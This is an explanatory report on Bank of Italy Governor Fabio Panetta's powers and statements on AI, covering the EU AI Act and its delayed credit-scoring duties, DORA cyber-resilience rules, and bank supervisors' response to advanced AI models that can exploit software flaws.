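# Fabio Panetta on the regulation and supervision of artificial intelligence

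## Who Panetta is and what he can decide about AI

Fabio Panetta is an Italian economist and central banker. Since November 2023 he has been Governor of Banca d'Italia (the Bank of Italy), the country's central bank, which helps run the euro and supervises banks and other financial firms. In his speeches, Panetta mostly discusses artificial intelligence as a possible way to improve Italy's weak productivity. He has also said, more briefly, what lawmakers and bank supervisors should do about it. How much these recommendations matter depends on his powers as Governor.

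Panetta spent most of his career at the Bank of Italy, which he now leads. He was a Deputy Governor there when he gave the speech *Monetary policy in the euro area* (2018) in Milan. From January 2020 to the end of October 2023 he sat on the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), the six people who run the ECB from day to day, and worked mainly on payments and the plan for a digital euro. He then succeeded Ignazio Visco as Governor of the Bank of Italy. Like every governor of a euro-area central bank, he has a seat on the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates and also approves decisions about large banks.

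Panetta's powers lie mostly in supervision rather than regulation, and he shares them with others. Regulation means making binding rules, such as an EU law on AI, while supervision means continuing oversight of individual banks and financial firms to check that they follow the rules and manage their risks. For example, a law might require a human to oversee the software that scores loan applicants. A supervisor would then ask a particular bank who that person is and whether they have ever overruled the software.

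### Which supervisor watches which bank

Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks. A bank normally joins this group once its assets pass €30 billion, but it can also qualify in other ways, such as by being one of the three biggest banks in its country. About 110 banking groups qualify, including Italy's UniCredit and Intesa Sanpaolo.

Each of these banks has its own supervisory team, led by an ECB official and including many staff from national supervisors. Banca d'Italia staff therefore work on UniCredit all year, but Banca d'Italia doesn't make the final decisions about it. When the team wants a binding decision, a draft goes to the ECB's Supervisory Board, where every national supervisor has a representative. The Board sends the draft to the Governing Council, and it takes effect unless the Council objects within a short deadline. Panetta's formal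 say over a large Italian bank is as one of more than two dozen Council members considering a draft that others wrote.

Banca d'Italia directly supervises the smaller banks. It can inspect them, ask for more capital, restrict their business and, in serious cases, remove their managers. The Governor and the four other members of the Directorate decide these measures by majority vote, and the Governor's vote breaks a tie. The ECB grants and withdraws the licence of every bank in the euro area, however small, and can give national supervisors guidelines on supervising the smaller ones.

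A case unrelated to AI shows how this works in practice. In July 2026 Panetta (2026), in *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation*, described to the Italian Banking Association how the treatment of old bad loans was changing. The ECB holds large banks to stricter criteria than small ones on bad loans granted before 26 April 2019. It had recently opened a consultation on guidelines under which national supervisors would bring small banks into line, with a fixed timetable for setting aside money to cover the full value of a bad loan. Banca d'Italia then announced that it would extend the approach to the rest of the Italian system, and began collecting up-to-date figures from the banks. The draft guidelines allow a gradual phase-in until the end of 2028 and some leeway for individual banks, including exemptions for some.

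So the ECB set the standard, and Banca d'Italia had discretion over pace and exceptions. Expectations about AI would probably be set the same way, and this may already have started. In June 2026 the technology news site TNW (2026) reported that the ECB had told euro-area banks to tighten their cybersecurity against attack tools that use AI. Big Italian banks get such instructions from the ECB, whatever Panetta says, while Banca d'Italia checks compliance at small cooperative banks.

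### Who writes the law on AI

The EU's general law on AI is the AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use is. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted it in 2024. Central bankers had no vote, but the ECB commented in a formal, non-binding opinion in December 2021, when Panetta was on the Governing Council, which adopts such opinions. When Panetta says today that EU rules on AI should be lighter, clearer or global, he is likewise a well-placed adviser whom the legislators may ignore.

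Banca d'Italia has more of a role once a law exists. The AI Act requires strict safeguards for uses it classes as high-risk, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness. When a bank uses a high-risk system in its financial services, the Act by default makes the national financial supervisor responsible for checking it, and Italy's 2025 AI law confirms that role for Banca d'Italia. Banca d'Italia also writes detailed instructions for Italian banks on subjects like internal controls and IT, within the limits of EU and Italian law. These instructions are a modest form of regulation, and the closest it comes to making rules about AI.

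### What he can order and what he can only urge

Most of what Panetta says about AI falls into one of the rows below.

| What he might call for | Who can make it happen | What Banca d'Italia can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large bank should control its AI and cyber risks better | The ECB | Supply staff to the supervisory team; Panetta has one seat on the Governing Council |
| A small bank should do the same | Banca d'Italia | Inspect, instruct and penalise |
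| Supervisors should use better tools themselves | Each supervisor | Build and use them, within the AI Act |
| The EU should change its AI rules | Commission, Parliament and Council | Advise |
| AI developers should talk to supervisors before releasing new models | The developers | Ask |
| Firms should adopt AI, workers should get training | Firms and the Italian government | Publish research and argue the case |

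The row about developers is the easiest to misread. In the Concluding Remarks of 29 May 2026, the Governor's yearly address on the Italian economy, Panetta disclosed that Banca d'Italia was in touch with global AI providers ahead of new releases to the financial sector, as Reuters' *Bank of Italy talking to AI firms over security risks for banks* (2026) reported. Those talks count as action because his institution is holding them. But Banca d'Italia does not supervise AI developers, and a company that stopped answering would break no banking rule. TNW's *Bank of Italy says it is talking to the world's big AI firms* made the wider point that nothing Panetta described in that address was a binding commitment. That seems right, and it is normal for a speech of this kind.

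Panetta also has no power to impose the productivity measures he recommends. Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main business newspaper, put the extensive use of AI at the start of the innovation drive he called for in his May address, but a supervisor cannot order a furniture maker to use AI. Nor can it order pension funds to invest more in start-ups, as Panetta would like them to. In his July speech to the banking association, he said the main obstacle to such investment is the Italian market, which is too small for big investors and too specialised for small ones, and that existing law already allows much more of it. He therefore has little to ask of legislators on this point and is left trying to persuade investors.

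Panetta describes his powers modestly, even where they are strongest. "Supervision can reduce risks, but it cannot replace corporate bodies," he told the bankers, and he called financial firms the first line of defence. He was discussing a few failures of small banks, some of them linked to unlawful conduct, and did not mention AI in the passage. But his statement about responsibility within a bank is general, and it would be odd if he made an exception for software. On that view, a bank that buys an AI model from an outside company and uses it to approve loans remains responsible for those loans.

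### His general view: the speeches of 2026

Panetta's official work already included AI in 2024, when he co-chaired the G7 finance track, the meetings of the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. AI became prominent in his speeches in 2026, when he discussed it at least five times between late May and late November, including to Italian bankers and at a research conference in Kyiv.

Panetta's fullest statement of his general outlook is a short speech, *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development* (Panetta, 2026). It opened a conference in Rome on 2 July 2026 that Banca d'Italia held with the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. He began with the speed of change, citing new models built for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with considerable autonomy, and portable computers with power that had required specialised infrastructure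 a few years before. He thought both would lower costs and bring AI within reach of more firms. He expected especially large benefits in manufacturing, where AI can help prevent equipment failures and cut waste, and also mentioned faster diagnosis in medicine.

Panetta then argued for intervening. He said that, as with every big technology, some activities will change profoundly and new ones will emerge, but the speed is different this time, so the transition "must be prepared and managed". He called for investment in skills, support for the workers most exposed, and making sure that the gains do not end up with a few firms, sectors or regions. These are jobs for governments and employers, and he did not mention the AI Act or bank supervision anywhere in the speech. He invoked Pope Leo XIV and Italy's President, Sergio Mattarella, for the principle that AI must stay at the service of people,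 and added that only on such terms would the public see the change as an opportunity instead of a threat. So he had a practical reason, as well as fairness, for caring about who gains, because people who expect to lose from AI will resist it and Italy will then miss the productivity it needs.

Spreading the gains is harder, and Panetta's speech in Rome has little on how to do it. The remedy he developed was finance. AI requires spending on software, data, research and reorganisation, which outsiders find difficult to value and which may pay off late or never, so Europe needs patient investors and deeper capital markets to fund it. That might well help more Italian firms adopt AI, but it does less about the small number of companies, most of them American, that sell the models and collect the fees. A region full of firms using AI could still send a good part of the gain abroad, a problem Panetta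 did not explore in the speech.

On 21 September Panetta discussed the role of central banks in a speech in Kyiv, Panetta (2026), *La sfida dell'innovazione* ("The challenge of innovation"), at the tenth annual research conference of the Ukrainian and Polish central banks. The Italian news agency's headline, reproduced on an aggregator page, Libero 24x7's *Panetta*, was that AI brings radical change and central banks should not stand by and watch. The page also has the opening words of a quotation in which Panetta lists "our economic models" and "supervisory tools". According to a second dispatch, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Panetta*, he argued that a central bank's credibility no longer rests only on stable prices and independence, but also on its ability to understand deep changes in the economy and respond to them without losing sight of its mandate. He said adapting is therefore becoming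 more important for keeping the public's trust.

The reports of Panetta's argument mostly concern economic analysis and don't specify which supervisory tools he wanted to change, or how. A 2025 Bank of Italy speech on AI in finance gives some background, though it should not be attributed to Panetta. In July 2025 the Bank of Italy and Ivass, the Italian insurance supervisor, were already working on AI tools to help their analysts untangle complicated ownership structures, judge whether a bank's proposed directors are fit for the job, and compare inspection findings across firms. The speech also named misconduct by financial companies and customer complaints as promising areas. Human supervisors were to keep the key role in judgement, and the tools had to comply with the AI Act, which also applies to European authorities.

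Panetta can do more about this than about anything else in the two speeches. Banca d'Italia can give its inspectors better software without anyone's vote, as long as the software is lawful. The need is fairly pressing, because a supervisor who has never worked with AI systems will struggle to question a bank that relies on them.

Panetta returned to the wider economy at an event in Fiuggi, south-east of Rome, on 19 November. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, he said that the transition needed "suitable policies" and that Italy should use AI more widely, although adapting could be costly and even painful for some firms and workers.

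## The EU's AI rules: protection without stifling experimentation

Panetta mentioned rules on AI a few times in his Concluding Remarks of May 2026, but described the legal framework he wants in the EU in only one sentence. In the official English text, the Bank of Italy's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026), he wanted a clear framework, shared across the EU, that protects firms and citizens "without stifling experimentation". The EU's AI Act already has roughly those aims, and the Bank of Italy has to enforce part of it. How much he was asking for depends on what the Act already requires and when those requirements take effect.

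### Risk tiers and dates

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties, and they include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. For limited-risk systems such as customer-service chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on firms that use the remaining systems, which are the majority. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules that depend on what the models can do.

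A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The rules start to apply on different dates for the two groups. The timetable below follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
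| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
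| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. It postponed the credit scoring deadline by sixteen months and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Most of the rest of the Act took effect on 2 August as planned, and the National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the change for a broad pause.

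### A bank buys a credit-scoring model

Suppose an Italian bank buys a model from a software company and uses it to score households that apply for loans. The software company is the provider, because it puts the system on the market. The bank is the deployer, the Act's word for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority.

Most of the obligations apply to the provider. Before selling the system, the provider must identify and reduce its risks, train and test it on data of adequate quality, and write technical documentation that an inspector could follow. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside body, and then registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the system's performance.

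The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to a competent person with the authority to overrule the score. It must also monitor the system for problems, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before first use, it must assess how the model could affect applicants' fundamental rights, though the Omnibus lets it reuse parts of any existing data protection assessment. Where banking law imposes a similar duty, such as monitoring, a bank that complies with banking law also meets the Act's requirement.

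A bank becomes the provider and takes on the heavier duties if it puts its own name on the model, substantially modifies it, or adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants. The original supplier must then share its documentation, disclose known limitations and give the bank access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier that includes this restriction in its terms could leave the bank with all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to carry them out.

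Banca d'Italia checks all this in Italy, under the default rule for financial firms set out in the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Italy's government set out the details in a draft decree that it sent to parliament in July, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The accompanying report assigns credit scoring to Banca d'Italia, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance to Ivass. The national cybersecurity agency, ACN, is the general authority for AI systems on the market, while the digital agency, AgID, approves the bodies that certify them. The privacy authority covers some sensitive public uses, such as policing and border control. The draft also allowed these market authorities to demand information from providers and inspect without notice, which would give Banca d'Italia some power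 over a software company it doesn't otherwise supervise. The decree became law in October, as Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* reports.

The ECB supervises large banks like UniCredit, so Banca d'Italia's role there reverses the usual division of labour. In a formal opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) stressed that enforcing the Act is not its job, and warned that banks could receive conflicting guidance as a result. Large banks often use closely linked models to score borrowers and to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB assesses the capital model, while another authority assesses the scoring model, probably at a different time. The ECB asked for a legal right to share its findings with the AI authorities, but conceded that this would not fully solve the problem.

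The ECB also wanted the law to state that simple statistical formulas, such as logistic regression, are not high-risk AI when banks use them alone for credit scoring. These formulas give fixed weights to factors like income and existing debts, so a bank can show why an applicant scored badly. Banks have long used them, and supervisors already examine them closely. A bank needs to know whether an old scorecard counts as high-risk AI before it budgets for compliance. Panetta sits on the ECB's Governing Council, which adopted the opinion, but it is the institution's view and may not be his.

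Borrowers may have to wait beyond the new date, 2 December 2027, for the Act's protection. If a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of a scoring model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Many such models are probably in use already. In *Artificial intelligence in finance* (2025), Luigi Federico Signorini, then Panetta's senior deputy, put the share of larger Italian banks using AI and big data to assess creditworthiness at about three-quarters. His figure does not separate loans to households, which the Act covers, from loans to firms, which it doesn't. Banks rebuild their scoring models from time to time, so the number of exempt models should fall, but the law sets no end date for the exemption.

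### Panetta's case for wider use

In the part of his May address on AI in the Italian economy, Panetta talked mostly about getting firms to use AI and discussed the law only near the end. Za and Fonte, who covered the speech for Reuters, led with productivity and did not mention rules.

About 30% of Italian firms use AI, Panetta said, but only around 5% use it intensively. Most firms with generative AI use it to write text, which helps individual employees without changing how the business works. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the share of AI users lower for 2025, at 16% of Italian firms with at least ten employees, against 20% across the EU and 26% in Germany. Panetta feared a repeat of the 1990s, when Italian firms were slow to adopt computers and the internet, and productivity suffered for decades.

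Panetta gave two scenarios for what AI could add to annual labour productivity growth: 0.2 percentage points if it spreads slowly, and more than 1 point if it spreads quickly and widely. Output per hour in Italy's non-financial private sector has grown by only 6% since the turn of the century, or less than 0.25% a year, so even the slow scenario would nearly double the recent pace. But only the fast scenario would offset the shrinking workforce. Panetta had estimated in 2025 that GDP would fall by 11% between 2024 and 2040, or about 0.7% a year, if productivity stood still and employment rates did not rise. The study behind the two scenarios was still unpublished when he spoke, so his audience could not check its assumptions.

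Panetta did not expect the market to produce the fast scenario on its own. A parts maker that adopts AI also benefits its suppliers and customers but pays the full cost itself, so it tends to invest too little. Demand from small firms is scattered, which discourages specialist suppliers from setting up.

He therefore proposed targeted public help instead of general subsidies. Support centres would help firms find suitable tools, as Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes do, and Italy's existing efforts would need steadier funding. The state would buy advanced AI early, in areas such as healthcare or energy, so that the first suppliers had a customer. He also wanted more venture capital, wider use of AI in public offices, easier access to computing power, secure data sharing between firms in a supply chain and, last on his list, a clear legal framework.

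Panetta said that promoting AI does not require large amounts of public money, and that even the most active countries rarely spend more than 0.5% of GDP on it. For Italy, though, that would be roughly €11 billion, which is a lot for a government with so much debt.

Panetta gave his reason for wanting clear rules in an endnote: without clear and stable guidance, firms struggle to estimate compliance costs and legal risks, so they delay investment or scale it back. He cited a 2025 report by the OECD, the consultancy BCG and the business school INSEAD. This is an argument for clarity and stability, which strict rules can provide as well as light ones. "Without stifling experimentation" suggests some limit on how heavy the rules should be, but he named no duty that he would remove.

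Panetta complained that Europe is slow to carry out its plans. InvestAI, an EU initiative to raise money for AI, was supposed to invite bids by the end of 2025 for gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, but it had published no call by mid-May 2026. The EU had also presented less than half of the competitiveness and security proposals it had announced for 2025 and 2026, and had adopted less than a quarter of those. He did not blame the AI Act for Europe's weakness in AI, and mentioned it by name only in another endnote, in a list of things the EU has already done.

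Christine Lagarde, the ECB's President, had given a similar warning in November 2025, saying that Europe had missed the chance to be a first mover in AI and would put its future at risk unless it removed the obstacles to using it. She and Panetta agree that a latecomer can still gain a great deal by adopting what others have invented. But Lagarde stressed clearing obstacles, while Panetta stressed finishing what the EU had already started, such as building gigafactories, which cutting back the AI Act would not achieve.

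### Whether clearer rules would get more firms to use AI

Panetta's evidence suggests that clearer rules would help somewhat. In the Eurostat survey he cited, 10% of Italian firms said they had considered AI but not adopted it. The obstacle they named most was a lack of skills, followed by regulatory uncertainty, poor data and legal risks. Two of those four concern the law, so he had grounds for raising it. But clearer law will not lead a firm to adopt AI if nobody there can choose or run a system. And if 16% of firms used AI and another 10% had considered it, about three-quarters had done neither, and the wording of the AI Act is unlikely to be stopping them.

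The Act also places few demands on many of the uses Panetta hopes for. In Rome in July he talked about factories using AI to prevent breakdowns and cut waste. The Omnibus makes it clearer that AI used only to optimise performance or check quality is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A furniture maker that uses AI to waste less timber mainly has to help its staff understand the system. It would face the high-risk duties if it used AI to sort job applicants. So clearer rules matter most to banks, recruiters and makers of products like medical devices, and much less to the small manufacturers Panetta most wants to reach.

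### Whether the delay gives firms stability

Panetta spoke on 29 May, before Parliament's final vote on the postponement. He did not mention the postponement in the address or indicate whether he supported it. It can still be judged by his test of clear and stable guidance.

Supporters of the delay argue, with good reason, that firms could not have known how to comply by August 2026. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which turn phrases like "data quality" into detailed technical steps that an engineer can follow. Authorities presume that a provider that follows the standards complies with the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also attributes the delay to the wish to have standards and guidelines ready before the duties begin. National authorities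 were late too. Italy's decree on their powers took effect on 23 October 2026, nearly three months after Banca d'Italia would have had to start checking credit scoring under the old timetable. The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented them as helping companies while leaving the law's main provisions in place.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real, giving the EU only more time. If she is right, a bank that found the duties excessive in 2026 will find them just as excessive in December 2027. Someone who wants stronger protection would instead object that households must wait another sixteen months for it, and that every model sold in the meantime may qualify for the exemption.

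The delay also makes the rules less stable. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while those that did nothing guessed right, so more may wait next time. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the others. If those are late again, firms will reasonably expect another postponement.

On balance, the delay fits Panetta's reasoning better than the old date did. Under the old date, firms would have faced heavy duties without standards and been unable to work out what compliance would cost, as his endnote describes. The delay loses this advantage if the standards arrive only weeks before December 2027, because a software company needs time to rebuild and test a product. The Omnibus also gave governments an extra year, until August 2027, to open regulatory sandboxes, the part of the Act that deals most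 directly with experimentation. In a sandbox, firms can try out new AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them.

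## Advanced AI models and the security of banks

A bank that avoids most of the AI Act's duties by not using high-risk systems can still be attacked with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

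AI's ability to exploit flaws is by itself a concern for banks. The consultancy PwC (2026) explained in slides for Italian bankers that AI can combine several minor flaws, each of which a bank might have tolerated, into one serious attack. It can also write attack code too quickly for a bank to respond at its usual pace.

US authorities called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting, and the ECB prepared to ask euro-area banks how ready they were, according to RTÉ's *European banks can withstand current shocks, watchdog head says*. At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, officials treated Mythos as an urgent threat to financial stability, as PYMNTS's *Financial Officials Sound Alarm About Anthropic's Banking Risk* reported.

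Europe's banks also could not use the model to check their own systems. Frank Elderson, Vice-Chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in May that they had no access yet and therefore had to move even faster. Several large US banks did have access and were already making repairs, according to Statement's *AI Is Reshaping Cyber Threats, ECB Warns Banks to Act* (2026). The ECB called banks to a meeting on 26 May to press them to act faster, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB convenes European banks to tackle cyber threat by Claude Mythos* reported. Some large Italian banks also discussed Mythos with Banca d'Italia that month.

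### What Panetta announced

Panetta gave his Concluding Remarks three days after the ECB's meeting. He referred to news of "advanced AI models" that could detect weaknesses in IT systems with unprecedented speed and depth. He thought such models could help banks repair flaws sooner and also help criminals exploit them, particularly where a bank's defences were inadequate. He did not name Mythos or Anthropic, but Reuters linked his remarks to Mythos and gave Anthropic as an example of the companies Banca d'Italia had contacted. Given the timing, Reuters was very probably right about the model, though Panetta did not confirm which companies he meant.

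According to the Bank of Italy's English text, the bank was in contact with AI developers so that it could make proper use of new models, once they became public, to protect its own IT systems and those of Italian financial firms. It had also begun talks with national authorities, financial firms and their IT suppliers. It was working with the European institutions to get the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applied quickly and in a coordinated way. DORA sets out how financial firms must manage IT and cyber risks.

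Panetta mentioned the talks in a passage about cyber risks and said their purpose was protection. TNW interpreted them as a central bank nudging lenders to adopt AI. Panetta does want more firms to use AI, and he argued for it at length elsewhere in the same address. But if he was encouraging banks to use it here, it was to defend themselves, presumably by scanning their own software for flaws.

As evidence, he said that IT incidents rose by 80% in 2023-25 compared with the previous three years, and that cyber incidents, which he counted within that total, doubled. He spoke of Italian banks, but according to an endnote the figures also cover payment institutions and electronic money institutions. None of the incidents caused significant losses, but supervisors found shortcomings in how firms managed these risks.

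These figures provide little evidence about AI because they include ordinary IT failures as well as attacks, Panetta gave no totals, and the period ends before Mythos appeared. DORA also changed the reporting rules in January 2025, which may account for some of the rise. The figures do suggest that firms were already having more trouble before attackers could get tools like Mythos.

In *Finance and innovation for the future of the economy*, a July 2025 speech to the Italian Banking Association, Panetta (2025) had given a more direct sign of AI's effect. He cited industry data on current accounts that criminals had opened online using deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or voices. There were no recorded cases in 2023 and about 250 in 2024, out of 500,000 new accounts (0.05%).

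### One flaw in a hundred banks

DORA has applied since January 2025. Panetta referred his audience to a notice by Banca d'Italia (2024), which said the law aims to harmonise digital resilience requirements across European finance. Its main duties are easier to follow with an example in which a hundred small banks rent their online banking software from the same IT company, and someone uses an AI model to find a flaw in the software that lets an intruder into customers' accounts.

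Each bank should be able to tell at once that it has the software, because DORA requires an inventory of IT systems and a register of contracts with third-party IT providers. A bank with an incomplete list could lose days working out whether the flaw affects it. DORA also requires banks to test the systems behind their important services at least once a year, so one of the hundred might have found the flaw earlier. The most important financial firms must also let testers imitate a real attack on their live systems.

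The supplier then writes a patch, and the banks have to decide how fast to install it. According to Radiocor's *Assicurazioni*, Paolo Angelini, the new president of the insurance supervisor Ivass, said in June 2026 that drastically speeding up patches conflicts with the need to limit the operational risks of any change to an IT system. He was speaking about insurers, but banks face the same choice. A faulty patch installed overnight without proper testing could take all hundred banks offline, even without an attack. DORA requires firms to repair flaws promptly and to control changes carefully, and leaves them to decide much of the balance between the two.

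If an intruder gets in first, the bank must contain the damage, restore its services and report any major incident to its supervisor. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than a day after it notices the problem. A fuller report follows within three days and a final one within a month. Supervisors who receive dozens of similar reports in one morning can see that the banks share a problem, which no single bank could know.

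In July, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets warned that AI tools could create risks for the whole financial system by targeting flaws in shared infrastructure and single points of failure (EIOPA, *ESA Statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). Panetta had made a similar point in May, when he said that a local disruption can spread widely through long supply chains that depend on a few companies.

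### Who is responsible

Panetta held banks responsible for protecting their systems and keeping them running, even when they use third-party providers. DORA already makes this the law. He added, less precisely, that the providers share "similar responsibilities". A provider's duties to a bank come mostly from their contract, which DORA requires to cover matters such as inspections and help during an incident. Supervisors directly oversee only providers that EU authorities have designated as critical. For other providers, Panetta was describing what he expects more than what a supervisor can enforce.

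He also said that the response must go beyond technology. A bank's executive bodies have to set up sound controls, assign responsibilities clearly and draw up plans for acting quickly. They also have to pay for equipment and skilled staff, which he thought they should do now, while profits are high. In the example, somebody at each bank needs the authority to shut down online banking on a Sunday night, and should know in advance that they have it. Migliavacca and Pollicino (2026) make the same case from a legal angle in *Governare l'intelligenza artificiale*, arguing that boards must turn technical weaknesses into decisions about procedures, skills and responsibilities, without pretending that total control is possible.

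The ECB's message to large banks was almost identical. Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, told the European Parliament in July that management bodies "must take clear ownership" of the issue and that current profits left room for several years of investment. She also said that the ECB's tests and inspections had found weaknesses in essential measures, including scanning for flaws and controlling access to systems (Buch, 2026, *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*).

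Those findings support Panetta's decision to press for DORA rather than a new law. A bank that doesn't scan for known flaws has many problems to fix before it needs special rules on AI. His deputy Chiara Scotti had already made the argument explicitly in April. In *From Analysis to Action*, Scotti (2026) said that AI agents may increase the speed and scale of attacks, but that this intensifies risks existing cyber rules already cover.

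The weak point in this argument is that DORA may contain the right duties and still leave firms too slow, if a yearly test finds a flaw that an attacker could have found and used in an afternoon. Scotti seemed aware of this, because she also wanted resilience tests to be more forward-looking and include AI scenarios, such as tampering with the data used to train a bank's model. She saw value in reporting near misses too, so that supervisors could learn from failed attacks.

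### Banks' own use of AI

A bank also takes on risks when it uses AI itself. In his July 2025 speech, Panetta concentrated on the use of AI to assess creditworthiness, in which large banks are well ahead of small ones. He said that AI can widen access to finance for sound businesses with short credit histories, but that banks must not put it to "unquestioned use". He said they need to assess these complex tools over long periods and in different phases of the economic cycle. A model trained only on data from good years may be badly wrong about who will repay in a recession. He was especially concerned about distortions in lending to households, and noted that the EU's AI rules cover them.

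His deputies said more about dependence on suppliers. Signorini warned a few days later that many firms could come to rely on a small number of providers concentrated in a few places. He reported that Italian financial firms' investment in projects using AI had more than quadrupled in two years, and called for a "pragmatic and flexible approach" that adapts quickly as the technology changes. Scotti said that boards and senior management are responsible for AI. She added that an arrangement with a supplier can seem unimportant and still spread risk through the system unnoticed.

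Scotti was closing a conference on a report that Banca d'Italia had worked on with the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *L'intelligenza artificiale nei mercati finanziari italiani* (2026) covers ways to encourage wider experimentation with AI in Italian financial markets while managing the risks. Its suggestions, grouped into eight areas in the *Policy considerations* chapter, are mostly for the Italian authorities. Among other themes, Scotti highlighted the need to clarify and simplify how the AI Act fits with financial law. Panetta cited the report in an endnote in May, but only for the general point that AI will change financial services, so its recommendations are not necessarily his.

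In November, Buch told euro-area finance ministers that AI could make banks more dependent on outside suppliers, according to Radiocor's *Banche*. By her figures, more than 85% of the banks under European supervision use AI tools, and over 40% consider at least one use highly relevant to their business.

### Small banks

Panetta expects a lot of small banks, and he has supplied much of the evidence for doubting that they can manage it. In self-assessments that Banca d'Italia collected in 2025, about 40% of the smaller banks did not expect to comply fully with DORA until September of that year, about eight months late. They had the most trouble managing IT risks and outsourcing. Supervisors had also found incomplete IT inventories, weak controls on access to sensitive data and boards that were barely involved. In the example of the shared flaw, a bank with those failings would be slow to discover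 that it used the flawed software, and its board would have made few decisions in advance.

Panetta explained in the same speech that technology has high fixed costs, so small banks mostly buy it from others and can come to depend on the seller over time. The argument that banks should invest while profits are high is also weaker for small banks, which he said in May were still less profitable than large ones. They have plenty of capital, which would absorb losses from an attack but would not replace a security team.

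A director of a bank with twenty branches can be legally responsible for its software without being able to judge whether the code is safe. The bank can demand an inspection, and under DORA several customers can carry one out together, but the bank has little leverage if switching suppliers would take two years. Making the bank responsible is still sensible, because it would have less reason to check anything if it could pass the blame to its supplier. But when many banks share a supplier, having each board question it separately is a poor way to fix a single flaw. Banca d'Italia can probably achieve more by dealing with the supplier directly. Panetta said in 2025 that Banca d'Italia had stepped up its controls on suppliers as well as on banks, and he included IT suppliers in the talks he announced in May.

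### AI developers and early access

DORA applies to AI developers only in part. If a bank pays for access to an AI model, the developer becomes a third-party provider, and the bank must register the contract and manage the risk. The EU authorities can oversee a provider directly once they designate it as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

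A developer can also endanger banks that have never been its customers, by releasing a model that criminals use. DORA places no duty on the developer in that role. The developer does not have to warn Banca d'Italia before a release or let Italian banks test the model first. The AI Act has rules on serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models, but the European Commission enforces them.

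Panetta said his aim was to use new models properly once they were public, which is also when criminals can get them. He did not claim that his contacts with developers had secured early access. Preparation would still help, because a bank with staff and test systems ready can start scanning on the first day. It would not give Italian banks the head start that some US banks had with Mythos.

The gap has since narrowed. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). European banks could then use much of the same technology. But a bank's security team asks many of the questions a hacker would ask, so such safeguards may hinder its work.

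If early access depends on persuasion, the euro area has a better chance of getting it if its authorities ask together. A developer has more reason to listen to the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks than to one national central bank. In *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, Angeloni (2026) urged the ECB and national supervisors to treat AI both as a risk to the whole system and as a tool for stronger defences. Elderson (2026) raised the wider difficulty in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, a speech given five days after Panetta's, which described Europe as too dependent on outsiders for technology, among other things.

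### Follow-up since May

On 18 June Italy's macroprudential committee, which the Governor chairs and which monitors risks to the whole financial system, discussed frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Its minutes state that rapid progress in these models could make cyber attacks more likely in the short term (Comitato per le politiche macroprudenziali, 2026). A week later the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body with a similar task, issued a formal warning (*Segnalazione del Comitato europeo per il rischio sistemico*, 2026). *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call* (Campagne, 2026) reports that the board addressed the warning to supervisors and treated the models' cyber abilities as a material change in the risks to EU finance.

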